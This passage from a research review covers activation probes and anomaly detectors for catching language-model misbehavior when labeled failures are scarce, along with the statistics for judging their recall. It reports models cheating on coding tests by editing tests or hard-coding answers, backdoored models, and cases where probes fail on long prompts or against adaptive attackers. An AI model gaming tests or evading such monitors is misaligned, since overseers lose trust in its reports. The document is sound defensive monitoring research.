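Nearly all the successful examples in training came from another version of the task, in which the model could not edit the tests, so the gap could have come from a lack of test-editing examples. To rule this out, Jiang and colleagues trained new detectors only on runs with editable tests, using 294 positives for each label, drawn from the same problems. One detector uses activations recorded while the model writes its code. The other, a "self-report" probe, uses activations recorded after the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes".

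| Activations and training label | All attempts against honest runs | Failed attempts against honest failures | Successful cheating against honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| While writing, behavior | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| While writing, success | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| While writing, success, with failed attempts removed | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Self-report, behavior | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Self-report, success | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
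| Self-report, success, with failed attempts removed | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

With the success label, the self-report probe ranked an honest failure above a failed attempt at cheating about 84% of the time, partly because the negatives included attempts to cheat. Of the 56,323 runs with editable tests that this label counts as normal, 10,709 (19%) contain such an attempt. Hidden failures in an unchecked pool are the same problem, but the rate here is far higher than 1 in 10,000. Removing failed attempts from the negatives raised the scores but left them well below those for the behavior label, so the detectors also learned too little about failed attempts from the successful ones.

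The gap was much smaller when the model couldn't edit the tests and cheated by writing the expected answers into its solution. On failed attempts at this kind of cheating, one detector scored 0.992 after training on successes and 0.997 after training on behavior, though another scored 0.84 and 0.99. The gap was probably smaller because hard-coded answers look much the same whether or not they pass the tests.

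A monitoring team could easily make the mistake behind the success label, because reviewers can more easily confirm failures that had visible consequences. Jiang and colleagues' prompts told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so the rates of cheating are weak evidence about ordinary use. In a trial without that wording, where the model could not edit the tests, it took shortcuts in only 37 of 4,000 runs. With their old thresholds, the detectors caught 70 to 87% of these shortcuts and flagged at most 0.4% of honest runs. However, those detectors had trained on tens of thousands of labeled shortcuts rather than ten.

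### Backdoors with unfamiliar triggers

In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026), labels from known attacks seemed to help detect new ones. The detector measures how much the activation at the last prompt token changes from each layer to the next. For each layer, it computes how far that change is from the average over 200 clean examples, relative to the spread in each dimension. It then combines the layer scores into a single distance that accounts for correlations between layers.

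Min and colleagues tested a detector trained without attack examples on Llama-3-8B models with backdoors installed by seven different methods. It let through 9.4% of attacks on average. They also trained classifiers on the same layer scores with labeled attacks, leaving out one method at a time and testing on it. The best classifier, a small neural network, let through 5.6%.

This is some evidence that a few dozen numbers computed from clean data can make labels transfer, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers give no false-positive rate for the supervised classifier, and the unsupervised one flagged about 12% of clean prompts. One backdoored model produced backdoor-like outputs on clean prompts, and 77% of attacks on it got past the unsupervised classifier. That model accounts for 5.5 percentage points of that classifier's 9.4% average. Without it the average is 4.2%,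 but there is no matching figure for the supervised classifier.

The attacks were also only partly new. Every backdoor made the model either refuse or express negative sentiment, and the classifier's training data already included that misbehavior with other triggers. A team might expect similar transfer if its new failures have a new cause but a familiar result. The experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would catch a new kind of misbehavior.

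### Longer prompts, different rules and updated models

A probe can miss the same misbehavior when the harmless text around it changes. Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes on short prompts and found that existing designs failed on long ones. Averaging over tokens dilutes the signal, so 200 suspicious tokens in a 20,000-token prompt affect the average a hundredth as much as they would alone.

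MultiMax, one of their solutions, uses the highest token score instead of a weighted average. It handled long prompts better without training on them, which would have cost over ten times as much. But a long harmless prompt gives more tokens a chance to score high by luck. If token scores were independent and followed a standard normal distribution, the highest would average about 2.7 in a prompt of 200 tokens and 4.0 in one of 20,000. The team therefore needs long harmless prompts to set the threshold.

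Kramár and colleagues used long prompts, existing jailbreaks and automated attacks only for testing. They conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable design and varied training data. Their methods only partly solved jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, even though the training set included multi-turn attacks, and did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

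Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested a difference-of-means probe like the one in the worked example, built from about ten labeled pairs of compliant and violating texts from each source. They used 11 collections of text about regulations and safety, training the probe on all but one and testing it on the one left out, for each collection in turn. Its AUROC averaged 0.728, compared with 0.849 when it was trained and tested on the same collection. A classifier that used only word frequencies also averaged 0.728. When they left out all the safety collections or all the regulatory ones, the probe fell to about chance on the missing group.

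Thresholds transferred even worse than directions. With one threshold for all subjects, the false-positive rate at 95% recall was 77 to 94%. A probe can therefore rank new cases fairly well and still be useless until the team resets its threshold on normal records from the new setting.

Sadhu and colleagues also replaced the rule in each test case with an unrelated one or removed it. One detector flagged a company for keeping data for 400 days under a 90-day limit, and it still flagged the case after either change. The changes barely affected the accuracy of any probe or fast classifier they tested. Their best test pairs two rules with two situations, so that neither the rule nor the situation predicts the answer alone. A team monitoring for actions a user didn't permit could do the same by testing each action with and without permission. If the team trains a probe only on permitted routine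 work and forbidden unusual work, the probe may learn to detect unusual work, just as training on ten failures from coding can produce a detector for code.

Updating a model can also make a good probe perform worse. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) kept four kinds of probe fixed while applying 12 kinds of update to two open models. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1 to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54% of cases.

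Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present but in a different direction. Duan then realigned the activations without labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. This was easier than finding new failures, because the probe had already learned the distinction and the unlabeled data were needed only to show how the representation had moved.

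### A test that can credit the unlabeled pool

A team can test whether the unlabeled pool helps catch new kinds of failure by comparing a plain probe on raw activations with a semi-supervised detector that has the same labels plus the pool, both set to the same false-positive rate. The team should hold out every labeled failure of one kind, along with other records from the same tasks or sessions, measure recall on that kind, and repeat this for each other kind, because random splits would measure recall only on known kinds.

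If the semi-supervised detector uses more tokens, a better pooling method or extra synthetic failures, the plain probe should get them too. Otherwise, the team may credit the unlabeled data with an improvement that had another cause. It is also useful to test an anomaly detector trained without failure labels, because comparing the first two can't show whether the labels made the detector worse on new kinds of failure, as they did in the radio example.

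A kind of failure missing from the labeled examples may still be in the unlabeled pool. Some new failures will already be there when the team trains its detector, while others will appear only after an update. Unlabeled examples of a failure may help an encoder represent it, but they may also teach a classifier that it is normal. The team should therefore run the test both with and without these examples in the pool.

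Recall at the intended false-positive rate matters more than AUROC. On the runs with editable tests, two of Jiang and colleagues' detectors had nearly the same AUROC pooled over all problems (0.973 and 0.974), but at a 0.1% false-positive rate they caught 18% and 60% of attempts, respectively. In Duan's experiments, the typical drop for harmfulness probes was only 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

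Showing that a detector has a low false-positive rate takes many checked normal records. If none of n such records exceeds the threshold, the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 records without a false alarm.

### What ten out of ten supports

Suppose a detector catches all n held-out failures. If its true recall is r, the chance of this is rⁿ. The lowest recall that would produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

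r = 0.05^(1/n)

and this is the one-sided 95% lower bound on recall. It is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson method, which also handles tests with misses and which Sadhu and colleagues use to avoid reporting perfect scores.

| Held-out failures caught | Lowest recall consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 22% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 9 of 10 | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
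| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Catching 10 of 10 failures therefore supports a claim of about 74% recall, not 100%. Even this assumes the ten are independent, random examples of the failures the claim covers. Ten failures from one session provide little more evidence than one. Jiang and colleagues had 333 successful cheating runs with editable tests, but 80% of them came from three problems, so they calculated uncertainty by resampling whole problems instead of individual runs.

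The bound also applies only to the kinds of failure tested. If the ten failures comprise three kinds, with five, three and two examples, detecting all ten supports recall of at least 55%, 37% and 22% on the respective kinds. For a claim about unseen kinds, the sample size is three, the number of kinds tested. Detecting all three would support the claim that the method works on at least 37% of kinds, but only if future kinds were drawn at random from the same source as the first three. They aren't, because developers fix known problems and models change.

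Showing that unlabeled data improved recall requires even more held-out failures. Suppose it raises recall from 50% to 70%, with 25% of all failures caught only by the probe that uses unlabeled data and 5% caught only by the plain probe. A paired test would need roughly 60 held-out failures for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

Ye and colleagues prove a general bound for such comparisons. If a fraction a of the test records are anomalies, the number of records needed to measure a difference in recall to within a fixed error grows as 1/a². At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a 10-point margin and 95% confidence, the bound requires over a trillion records. This is very loose, since about 100 failures are enough to measure one detector's recall to within 10 points. A million random records contain about that many failures, but even a million are far too many to check by hand.

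### Choosing settings with no failures to spare

Each setting a team chooses using labeled failures leaves fewer of them for other purposes. Sadhu and colleagues use 40% of their labels to find the direction, 20% to choose a layer, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for the final test. With ten failures, there would be four for finding the direction and two for each of the other steps.

Using the same ten failures to train, tune and test a detector makes the result look too good. Suppose a team tries 20 settings, each with a true recall of 50%. If their results were independent, there would be a 68% chance that at least one setting caught eight or more of the ten. In practice, different settings miss many of the same failures, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller, but the team couldn't tell how large it was.

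The team can make several choices without any failures of the target kind. It can set the threshold using normal records alone. It can use other kinds of misbehavior, for which labels are plentiful, to choose the layer, the number of latents and the strength of any penalties, holding out one kind at a time for testing. It can then fix these settings before looking at the ten failures. This works if the best settings are similar across kinds, which the team can check on the kinds it has. If they differ, averaging the scores of several detectors is safer than choosing one.

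Validation data from a different setting can also mislead. Kramár and colleagues used only short prompts for validation and long ones only for testing. This makes the test fair, but the probe that does best on short prompts may not be the best one for long prompts. They also found that training the same probe from many random starting points and keeping the one that did best on validation data improved results on test data. They had enough labeled data to make that choice reliable, but a team with ten failures would not.

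### Can a few labels test the cluster assumption?

Ten labeled failures can give strong evidence that known failures cluster. If they were scattered at random in a pool of a million records, the chance that a given failure's nearest neighbor is one of the other nine would be about 1 in 100,000, so even two or three such pairs would be hard to explain by luck. But the failures might be close together because they came from the same task, and normal sessions on that task might lie just as close.

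Reviewing unlabeled neighbors can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the team reviews five random records from a cluster that contains a known failure, which takes 7.5 hours at 90 minutes per record. If all five are failures, the team can be 95% confident that failures make up at least 55% of the cluster, and so are the majority. If all five are normal, the team can be equally confident that failures are a minority, and labeling the whole cluster as failures would cause many false alarms.

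This check is only valid if the team fixes the clusters before looking at the failures. With ten failures and many possible clusterings, the team could probably find one that puts most of the failures together. It could use five failures to choose the clustering and the other five to test it, but even if all five test failures fell in the chosen cluster, the team could conclude with 95% confidence only that the cluster contains at least 55% of such failures.

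Labels can't establish that an unknown kind of failure forms its own cluster. A cluster in which reviewers have found only normal records could still contain a few failures. Even if every known kind forms a tight cluster, the next kind may be scattered among normal records.
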